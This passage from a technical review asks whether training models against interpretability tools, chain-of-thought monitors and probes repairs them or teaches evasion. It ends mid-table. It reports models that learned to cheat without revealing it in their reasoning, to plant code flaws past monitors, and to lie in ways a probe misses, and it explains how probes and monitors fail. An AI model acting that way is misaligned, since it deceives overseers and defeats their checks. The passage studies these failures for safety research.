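A network can change its map without changing a single prediction, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed in a few lines of algebra. A classifier first computes a raw score f_i, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as it turns an attention layer's raw scores into weights:

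p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the gradient map of logit i changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, the map for a class can look like anything.

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using the ears, x₁, and a photographer's watermark, x₂. The cat logit is x₁ + 4x₂ and the dog logit is 0. For the input (1, 1), the probability of a cat is 0.993, and the attribution map for "cat" is (1, 4), which shows that the network relies on the watermark. Adding g = −4x₂ to both logits changes them to x₁ and −4x₂. The probability is still 0.993, but the map for "cat" is now (1, 0).

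The watermark is still visible in the map for "dog", which has changed from (0, 0) to (0, −4). The shift doesn't change the difference between any two logits, so if the watermark affects that difference, at least one of the two maps must show it. But g can vary from image to image, so an auditor who looks only at the map for the predicted class could miss the watermark every time.

The shift affects plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when they are computed from a logit. It also affects Grad-CAM if g depends on the layer that Grad-CAM uses. It doesn't affect gradients of the probabilities, the log-probabilities or the loss. In the example, the gradient of the cat's probability is about (0.007, 0.027) both before and after the shift. Tests that alter the image and record the probability or the accuracy are also unaffected, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend them over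 tests that record the logit. Wang and colleagues' definition allows an attribution to explain either a logit or a probability, so a method's name alone isn't enough to tell whether the shift can affect its map.

Ross and colleagues' penalty uses log-probabilities, so g does not affect it. In the example, the watermark's entry in the penalised gradient is −3.95 with or without g. But g can affect a penalty on logit maps.

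Gradients of probabilities can also mislead when a network responds in steps. The shades in Decoy MNIST are 25 levels apart, so a network's output could in principle stay flat around each of the ten shades and change only between them. Its gradient with respect to the square would then be zero on every training image, even though it used the square to identify the digit. The test accuracy shows that Ross and colleagues' network didn't learn such steps, presumably because they are harder to learn than the shapes of the digits. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the penalty from the training points to a region around each of them, which leaves less room for such steps.

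Srinivas and Fleuret describe the opposite trick, which distorts the gradient of the loss by adding a small, rapidly oscillating term. Adding ε sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as mε for each pixel. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by up to 10.

If a network's maps are this unconstrained, it is odd that ordinary networks have sensible ones. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that logit gradients describe this model rather than the decision. They trained one network to improve that model and another to damage it. The second network had the noisiest maps but was more accurate than the first, at 74.9 per cent against 72.2.

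### Checking the repair with another map

If a penalty on one kind of map has really changed the network, other kinds of map should improve too. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six training methods this way in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They scored how strongly input-gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME maps highlighted the shortcut area. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Decoy MNIST and for skin photographs with coloured patches. Lower map scores are better.

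| Data and training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no penalty | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits, penalty on gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits, penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Skin, no penalty | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin, penalty on gradients | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Skin, penalty on Grad-CAM | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

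Training with a penalty based on one attribution method also improved the maps from other methods, but in every case by less. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the method used in the penalty.

A network can still score high on another map after the repair has worked. On the digits, the network with the gradient penalty did as well as one trained without any squares (both 98.8 per cent), so it can hardly still have depended on them. Yet its LIME score was 32.1, most of which must be LIME's own error.

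The skin results are harder to interpret. Penalising Grad-CAM reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 but did not change accuracy. A network that still used the patches, but whose Grad-CAM maps no longer showed them, would produce the same two results. Friedrich and colleagues, however, take the lower scores as proof that the training works even where accuracy does not improve. The drop in the LIME score, from 63.6 to 34.7, does suggest that something in the network changed. The patches occur naturally in these photographs, so there was no patch-free baseline for comparison.

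Friedrich and colleagues also trained with arbitrary masks in place of correct ones, a check similar to the randomisation tests. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty improved accuracy by 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones. CDEP improved it by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its benefit for that network depended little on where the person had marked the shortcut.

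### Changing the shortcut instead of the map

Researchers can tell whether training changed the network or only its attribution maps by altering the shortcut, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and measuring how the predictions change. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't distinguish the two, because a network that uses the shortcut also does well on that data.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran this test on small pictures of clothing placed over photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the label in up to 95 per cent of the training images. They measured accuracy on test images with random shortcuts. They also calculated

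Φ = (accuracy with only the clothing visible) − (accuracy with only the shortcut visible),

which is negative for a network that depends mainly on the shortcut.

Some networks trained with a penalty on gradient maps. Others trained on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing, a method that uses the same outlines but no maps. The map penalties raised the share of the map's importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The extra copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also made the networks rely more on the clothing.

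These figures probably overstate how well every method works, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, which is impossible without knowing the shortcut. The advantage of the extra copies also shrank when the shortcut was a tint, because cutting out the clothing doesn't remove its colour. Still, a 14-point improvement in the map doesn't show how much the network has changed.

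Like *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* found that a model's maps can fail to match its behaviour. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours while rewarding it for consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping a scan should flip its map. The brightest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36.0 per cent of scans, up from 27.2. They also deleted or restored parts of each scan in order of their importance on the map and recorded the network's confidence. Compared with an ordinary network, the one trained this way scored better on one such test (0.78 against 0.73), worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better) and the same on a third (0.57).

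The differences in the last three tests are about as large as the variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues used a single random seed. The tests also measure whether the map ranks regions correctly, not whether the network uses the tumour. It may not, because earlier research had shown that anatomy and the choice of slice can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. Covering the tumour and checking whether the network can still identify its type would be a more direct test.

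Developers still train models on attribution maps. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers vision transformers by adjusting their relevance maps, and chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for its record of stability and faithfulness. That record is a sensible basis for choosing a training signal, but it comes from networks that had not trained on the map and may not hold for those that have. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) instead trained networks on data with shortcuts, then compared its own method with the gradient penalty on clean test images. Its method did best on all three datasets. Clean images contain no shortcut to exploit, so this result is evidence about the networks and not just their maps.

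*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that if penalising an attribution map leads a network away from a known shortcut, the map must have contained some information about the shortcut. Such training therefore tests the attribution method, but it doesn't replace faithfulness tests on the finished network.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Someone has to notice a shortcut before they can mask it. To test whether attribution maps help people notice shortcuts, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the dependence by adding the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the signal's class,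 and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every combination of signal and class.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may well look only at images without one, and maps of those images can't highlight it. On hand X-rays without tags, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and the sound network, with an SSIM of 0.75. Plain gradient maps differed more, with an SSIM of 0.37. But gradient maps are noisy enough to differ between any two networks, and the engineer couldn't tell from this difference that a tag was the cause.

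On images with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each gradient map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one. These scores aren't probabilities, but they suggest that a bright tag is nearly as typical of a network that ignores the tag as of one that relies on it, which would put the likelihood ratio not far above 1. None of the attribution methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

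In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations. It fell to 3 with attribution maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and had used a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance.

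The result is not universal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, and concludes that some may. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attribution to the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the new maps highlighted the dark corners of some images, a shortcut they had not suspected. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and reports that this exposes patch shortcuts that conventional maps miss.

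Ross and colleagues had also tried to correct a model without knowing in advance which features to suspect. They trained a network, marked the features with its largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another network with a penalty for relying on those features, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, a single repeat recovered the accuracy lost to the squares, without anyone marking them by hand. After several repeats, some networks went back to using the squares. The procedure produces networks that make their decisions in different ways, and someone who knows the subject still has to choose between them.

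## Training on a detector or selecting with it

A developer can train a network with a detector, such as a map or a probe, by penalising the network for what the detector shows. The developer could instead keep the detector out of training, apply it once to the finished model, and discard the model if it fails. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses lead to very different results, although both favour models that pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of the dispute, repeats his argument and its numbers (CoT stands for "chain of thought").

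### Discarding the models that fail

A model is aligned if it has the aims its developers meant it to have, and misaligned otherwise. MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, only one in ten of which produces an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it just as misaligned.

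Suppose the developer picks ideas at random and tests each finished model. On average, 100 training runs give:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

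If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty. For the 81 models that would have failed, the smallest change that achieves this produces a similar model that passes but is still misaligned. All 100 models then pass, and 10 are aligned. MacDermott's 50 per cent follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10 per cent is a judgement about what training would probably do.

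MacDermott illustrates the difference between selecting with a detector and training on it with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to arrive may have looked up the translation. The sentence is a good test of French only for people who couldn't prepare for it.

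Selection is expensive, however, because only 18 per cent of runs pass. A developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a passing model, and about one developer in seven would still have none after ten runs. Few companies would discard that many runs of their largest model.

### How often training would have to work

The figure of 10 per cent assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned. Let *c* be the share of the 81 failing models that it does make aligned, and suppose that every model passes after training. The aligned share is then

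0.10 + 0.81*c*.

This exceeds the 50 per cent from selection if *c* is greater than 0.40/0.81, or about 0.49. Even if *c* were 1, only 91 per cent of the models would be aligned, because the 9 misaligned models that already pass never incur the penalty.

The threshold is lower for a developer who can't afford many runs. Suppose a company can pay for three, stops at the first pass, and releases the third model if none has passed. It ends up with an aligned model 23 per cent of the time, and training on the detector would do better if *c* were above 0.16.

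The quality of the test also matters. If only 1 per cent of misaligned models passed, 91 per cent of the models selected would be aligned, selection would take about ten runs, and *c* would have to exceed 0.91 for training to do better. A test that good might also be harder to evade, which would raise *c* too. MacDermott concedes that selection achieves little if only 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others. The aligned share then rises to about 2 per cent. If the pass rates were 90 and 45 per cent, training would beat selection if *c* exceeded about 0.02, but the developer would still almost certainly have a misaligned model, and the test would no longer detect it.

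Training on a bad test can also make aligned models worse, which the formula leaves out. If the test marks a model down for each mistake it admits, a model that never admits any will score better than an honest model with small flaws.

Supporters and critics of training on detectors therefore disagree largely about *c*. Researchers can determine it only by experiment, and they need a way to tell which models are aligned without relying on the detector.

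### Goodhart's law in selection and training

Selection is also a form of optimisation, so Goodhart's law applies to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, which was that any pattern people observe in statistics "will tend to collapse" once they try to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Goodhart was remarking on monetary policy, and Keith Hoskin later reformulated the law in the version that Marilyn Strathern made popular.

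*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so a basketball team that recruits by height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggests. Anyone who knows the strength of the correlation can allow for this with Bayes' rule, as MacDermott's calculation does. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate, like a patient who cools a thermometer to hide a fever. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the measure.

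If the developer picks training ideas at random, only regressional Goodhart arises. The penalty in training can also cause the other kinds, because it rewards any change that leads to a pass.

The harm from selection depends on how large the test's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines the measured score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true quality and *ξ* is the error. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of *M* brings half a point of *G* on average, however strict the selection. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and *M* and *G* can even be negatively correlated among those scores. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that it's safe to optimise hard when large errors are extremely rare, but not when they are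 fairly common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case in which further selection neither helps nor harms.

Suppose a computer marks 10,000 essays sensibly, except that a fault gives two random essays the highest marks. If a teacher keeps the top tenth, about two of the 1,000 essays are there by mistake, but if she keeps only the top essay, it is one of the two wrongly marked essays. A pass mark that 18 per cent of models reach is much more like keeping the top tenth than keeping only the top essay.

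Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared selection and training directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and they trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy score.

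With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The distance *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, the same measure of difference that saliency guided training uses. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, since under the usual assumptions about the errors it would only slow the rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists in newer methods, including direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

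These experiments weaken MacDermott's claim that selecting is different in kind from training. At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score. But Gao and colleagues selected much more strongly than MacDermott proposes. They picked the best of up to 60,000 answers, which is a KL divergence of about 10. Keeping any model from the 18 per cent that pass is a divergence of about 1.7, roughly the same as picking the best of 14. MacDermott's proposal also selects among models rather than single answers, and nobody can train 60,000 large models to choose from.

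### Training ideas that fail together

The 50 per cent figure assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. But the ideas come from people who read the same papers and train similar networks on similar data, so if one idea fails for a fundamental reason, the others may fail for the same reason.

If the ideas on the list are perfectly correlated, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them work and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, the probability that it is aligned is 50 per cent, as before. If the first model fails and the second passes, the probability is only 10 per cent, because the failure was evidence that the whole list is bad. After two failures and a pass, it is 1.2 per cent. Developers who keep going until a model passes will always get one, and on average 10 per cent of those models will be aligned, the same as without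 a test. The real correlation is presumably weaker, but a developer who reports a pass should still report how many models failed before it.

A related objection is that repeated selection gradually fits the training method to the test. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples used to build it but not on new ones, as an instance of Goodhart's law. A developer's choice of training method can be overfitted in the same way. Suppose that methods A and B each produce aligned models 10 per cent of the time, and that 90 per cent of the aligned models pass the test. Only 10 per cent of A's misaligned models pass, but 60 per cent of B's do, because they deceive people in a way that the probe misses. Overall, 18 per cent of A's models pass and 63 per cent of B's, so a developer who judges methods by their pass rate will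 choose B. But only 14 per cent of B's passing models are aligned, compared with 50 per cent of A's.

MacDermott accepts that real developers use earlier results to decide what to try next and can overfit to a test this way. But they already do this with validation data, the examples held back from training to compare versions of a model, and in practice it causes far less overfitting than training does. One reason is that a pass or fail gives the developer at most one bit per run, while a penalty in training gives a direction in which to move every weight at every step. The comparison with validation data may understate the risk, though, because a larger validation set reduces random errors, whereas a probe that misses one kind of deception will miss it in every model.

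A reply to MacDermott goes further and denies a sharp line between the two kinds of use. Almost anything developers train for has some correlation with alignment, and the text a language model learns from may contain examples of the test the developer is saving for the end. A detector can therefore lose some of its value even if nobody deliberately trains on it. But the choice of training method also affects the odds that a model is aligned before anyone tests it. Training on the test may reduce the likelihood ratio from 9 down to 1, but the developer still ends up with a model more likely to be aligned if that training also raises the prior odds of alignment more than ninefold. This is the condition on *c* in another form, since raising the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 requires a *c* of 0.49.

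The reply also suggests that developers use failed runs to identify and drop bad ideas, rather than simply trying again. This helps when ideas fail together, but it also carries more information from the test into the design of the next model. The reply adds that selection may work best early in training, when a misaligned model is less able to fake a pass.

### The dispute over reserving interpretability for testing

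Many of these detectors come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that penalising a model whenever a detector finds misaligned thoughts favours better thoughts, but also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his summary, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky allows for some of both effects, so his argument doesn't imply that *c* is zero.

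Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output by some method, and people use a technique to examine that method. Under his rule, developers may train on the output, but never on the method or on what the technique shows, because they use the technique to detect misbehavior.

Mowshowitz was discussing an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found cheating in its chain of thought. At first the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Mowshowitz's explanation is that honest work satisfies the monitor more easily than deception does, so the model learns to work honestly first but eventually learns to deceive. If so, *c* depends on how long training lasts, and a short trial would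 overestimate it. OpenAI also tried using the monitor only to reject the attempts it flagged, which didn't help much either.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* relays Josh Levy's objection that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, which made hiding the reasoning unusually easy. The review also describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded a model for planting security flaws in code. The model learned to evade a monitor that read only the code, and another that read both the code and the model's reasoning. When Anthropic trained against both monitors at once, the model couldn't use its reasoning to plant more flaws without alerting the second one. Several monitors with different weaknesses may therefore be much harder to evade than any one of them, although researchers have tried few combinations. Experiments with probes have produced both honest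 and evasive models, depending on the probe's accuracy and how training used it.

Mowshowitz's rule is hard to follow completely. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes a fable by the researcher known as davidad, in which Frog blocks the training signal from reaching the chain of thought and Toad points out that "there is still selection pressure". OpenAI raised a similar concern about its own practice. If developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and fix only those, they may leave in place the kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect. OpenAI had found no evidence of this at the time.

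Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the rule against training on a network's internals in February 2026. Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, including ordinary training on outputs that look good to a judge, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. In Nanda's view, the answer depends on facts that nobody has established, so researchers should do the experiments. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as that a model should do the right thing for the right reason and not because it has noticed a test. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test, in which case training on internals would sacrifice less.

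Bronson Schoen replied that the rule follows from the need to keep a detector out of training. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its chain of thought, and if that fails, its activations. If they train on the activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, they may have no other check left. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

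Nanda answered that interpretability is a large collection of tools, and that a model which fools one kind of probe may not fool another. This supports training on some tools and keeping others out of training, but only if the tools don't fail in the same cases. Developers would need to check that before relying on the held-out tools.

Goodfire wants to avoid some of the conflict by changing how training uses the tools. Thomas McGrath of Goodfire gives the example of arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them learns both arithmetic and pirate talk. Removing the pirate part of each weight update eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath says some algorithms let developers choose which of the two the model learns without working against the data. Such a method could have a higher *c*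 than a penalty, since it changes what the model learns from each example rather than acting only after bad behaviour appears.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post responding to Goodfire, asked whether this was just another case of the forbidden technique. In one response, Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the danger but thinks the human brain avoids it. He says the brain learns beliefs from prediction errors and desires from rewards that depend on those beliefs, so rewards change only the desires and can't distort the beliefs. In the thermostat example, this is like letting the controller adjust the heater but not the sensor. Nobody knows how to separate beliefs from desires in a language model's weights, so for now this is a research idea, not a defence of existing methods.

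Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that researchers can use detectors to study how to prevent misalignment, by iterating against them or even training on them, and that more robust detectors are more useful for this.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some detectors and keeping others for evaluation. It also lists alternatives to a penalty when a detector finds something. Developers can fix the task that made cheating possible, drop the flagged examples from training, or write down the principle that the model violated and train on that.

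McGrath's version of the split assigns tools by how much compute they need. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can examine the finished model slowly and thoroughly. McGrath says any such scheme would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

MacDermott's numbers can be used to estimate the effect of training on one test and selecting with another, if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. Selecting with both tests gives 90 per cent aligned models but takes about 11 runs per model. If the developer trains on the first test with a *c* of 0.3 and selects with the second, 82 per cent of the passing models are aligned, and each takes only 2.7 runs. But this assumes that training on the first test doesn't affect the second. If it taught half of the remaining misaligned models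 to pass the second test as well, the aligned share would fall to 48 per cent, slightly worse than selecting with a single test and training on neither.

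## Experiments that train on probe readings

The value of training on a detector depends on *c*, the share of failing models that such training really repairs, and on how well other detectors work afterwards. Several groups have trained language models on the readings of probes for lies, toxic replies, false claims and harmful instructions. These experiments measure how often a few trained models still misbehave. They do not measure *c*, which would take many separately trained models.

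### Fitting a linear probe

To fit a probe for dishonesty, researchers record a language model's activations at one layer, a list of numbers *h*, for answers that someone has labelled honest or dishonest. Some use the activations at the last token only, and others average over the whole answer or treat every token as a separate example. The probe then computes a score

z(h) = w · h + b,

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that dishonest answers get positive scores and honest ones negative scores. The usual method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. The language model's own weights stay as they are.

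Using a probe to flag dishonest answers requires a cutoff score. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but misses more lies. AUROC depends only on how well the probe ranks dishonest answers above honest ones, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still flag nothing if every score is below the cutoff.

### How the score enters training

The most direct method adds the probe's output to the training loss:

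(error on the task) + λ × (probability of dishonesty).

Training calculates how each of the network's weights affects this sum, so the gradient passes through the probe into the layers below it.

Reinforcement learning can use the score as a reward instead. The model writes several answers, a program scores them with the probe, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Usually the score is treated as a constant, so no gradient passes through the probe. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write the gradient of a penalty based on the probe's score as a sum of two terms. The first changes which answers the model produces, and the second changes the score of a given answer. Treating the score as a constant removes the second term.

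The activations can still drift between updates if the program reads them from the model it is training. To prevent this, the program can run the new answers through a frozen copy of the original model and read the probe there. The score then depends only on the text, so the model can improve it only by changing what it writes.

Developers can also use a probe earlier, to label data. They often train models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and a probe can help them decide which one.

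### What can happen to a probe

After any of these procedures, researchers might find that the model behaves better, that the old probe still works, or that they can fit a new probe to the changed model. None of these findings implies the others.

Suppose each activation in a layer is a pair of numbers (h₁, h₂). Honest answers sit at (−1, 0), dishonest ones at (1, 0), and the probe computes z = 2h₁. It assigns a probability of dishonesty of 88 per cent to the dishonest answers and 12 per cent to the honest ones. If training lowers h₁ by 3 for every answer, the dishonest answers move to (−2, 0) and their probability falls to 2 per cent. The probe no longer flags anything, but it still ranks every dishonest answer above every honest one, so its AUROC is still 1 and a lower cutoff would repair the probe.

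Training could also move the honest answers to (0, −1) and the dishonest ones to (0, 1). The old probe would then give every answer the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, but a new probe that reads h₂ would separate the two groups perfectly. Or the dishonest answers could end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the honest ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate these groups, but the product of the two activations does. The model might tell exactly the same lies in every case.

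Fel and colleagues found versions of these changes in real networks. A concept can drift away from the direction a probe reads, disappear from the layer, or remain only in combinations of activations that a linear probe misses.

A frozen probe stays the same while the model trains. Researchers refit a probe by training it again on the changed model, either once at the end or repeatedly during training. A held-out probe never influences the model's training. These terms describe only the probe. A frozen probe may read either the changing model or a frozen copy of it, with quite different results.

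### Lie detectors that label the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated a company that cannot afford to check every answer its model gives. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

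The researchers fitted a linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to label the rest. They imagined a company in which cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless something warns them, and an expert reviews any answer that the probe flags. Instead of using real raters and experts, they simulated both with a formula. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe missed scored 2 and a lie that it caught scored −1. The preferred answer was picked at random, with better odds for higher scores, so a lie that the probe missed was preferred to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. The best strategy for a model trained on these labels is therefore to lie in ways that the probe misses.

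Cundy and Gleave trained on the labels with two algorithms. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the ready-made pairs without having its own answers scored.

Models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. A probe that caught 57 per cent of lies led to a model that lied in 93 per cent of its answers, while one that caught 95 per cent led to a model that lied in 8 per cent. With DPO, the rate of deceptive answers rose gradually as the probe got worse and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

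The original Llama model already gave deceptive answers to 22 per cent of the test questions, mostly where the background said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie or where the lie was trivial. So if a DPO model lies 20 per cent of the time, training on labels that favoured lying has not made it lie more, but it is hardly more honest than the original. GRPO with a very accurate probe produced the clearest improvement.

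The result depended on the probe's accuracy, the model's freedom to explore, and the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to an honest starting point. With a probe that caught around 70 per cent of lies, a weak penalty led to about 90 per cent undetected lies, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 91 per cent. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the more accurate probe leaves too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they have in common.

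This protection may weaken as models improve, because a more capable reward model could learn the pattern from fewer examples. With a reward model trained directly on the values 2, 1 and −1, GRPO needed a more accurate probe to produce honest models. But lies may also be easier to detect in larger models. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

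Three commercial models, including GPT-4o, wrote the examples, and the labels came from how the examples were written. GPT-4o also judged the trained models' answers. Using it for both is not ideal, but as judge it only had to check whether an answer contradicted the background, and it agreed with people 91 per cent of the time. Errors of that size could not make an 8 per cent rate of lying look like 93 per cent.

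Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to label pairs of replies in a smaller experiment. They had the one-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A linear probe scored the replies for toxicity, and DPO trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 per cent, or to 15 per cent when ten probes voted. It fell to 11 per cent when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs.

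This comparison is weak. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the largest difference between the methods is four replies, and they ran everything with one random seed. They also used the same text classifier to label the examples for the probes, choose the pairs in the comparison run and score the final models, so the comparison run was trained on the measure used to evaluate it. If the classifier misses sarcastic insults, for instance, the probes will probably miss them too, and the error will not show up in the final score.

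### Rewards read from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study by Goodfire from February 2026, used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. To get labels, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look up each claim in the answers on the web. They then fitted probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. (These probes are not linear. They use a small attention layer to decide which tokens to read.)

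One probe flags claims that are probably false. In a separate prompt, the model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Other probes estimate whether Gemini would accept a retraction or correction, and their estimates serve as the reward. These reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Gemma also judges whether the text is legible and specific, which makes it harder to earn a high reward with nonsense.

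The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but that figure describes the trained model working together with the probes. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
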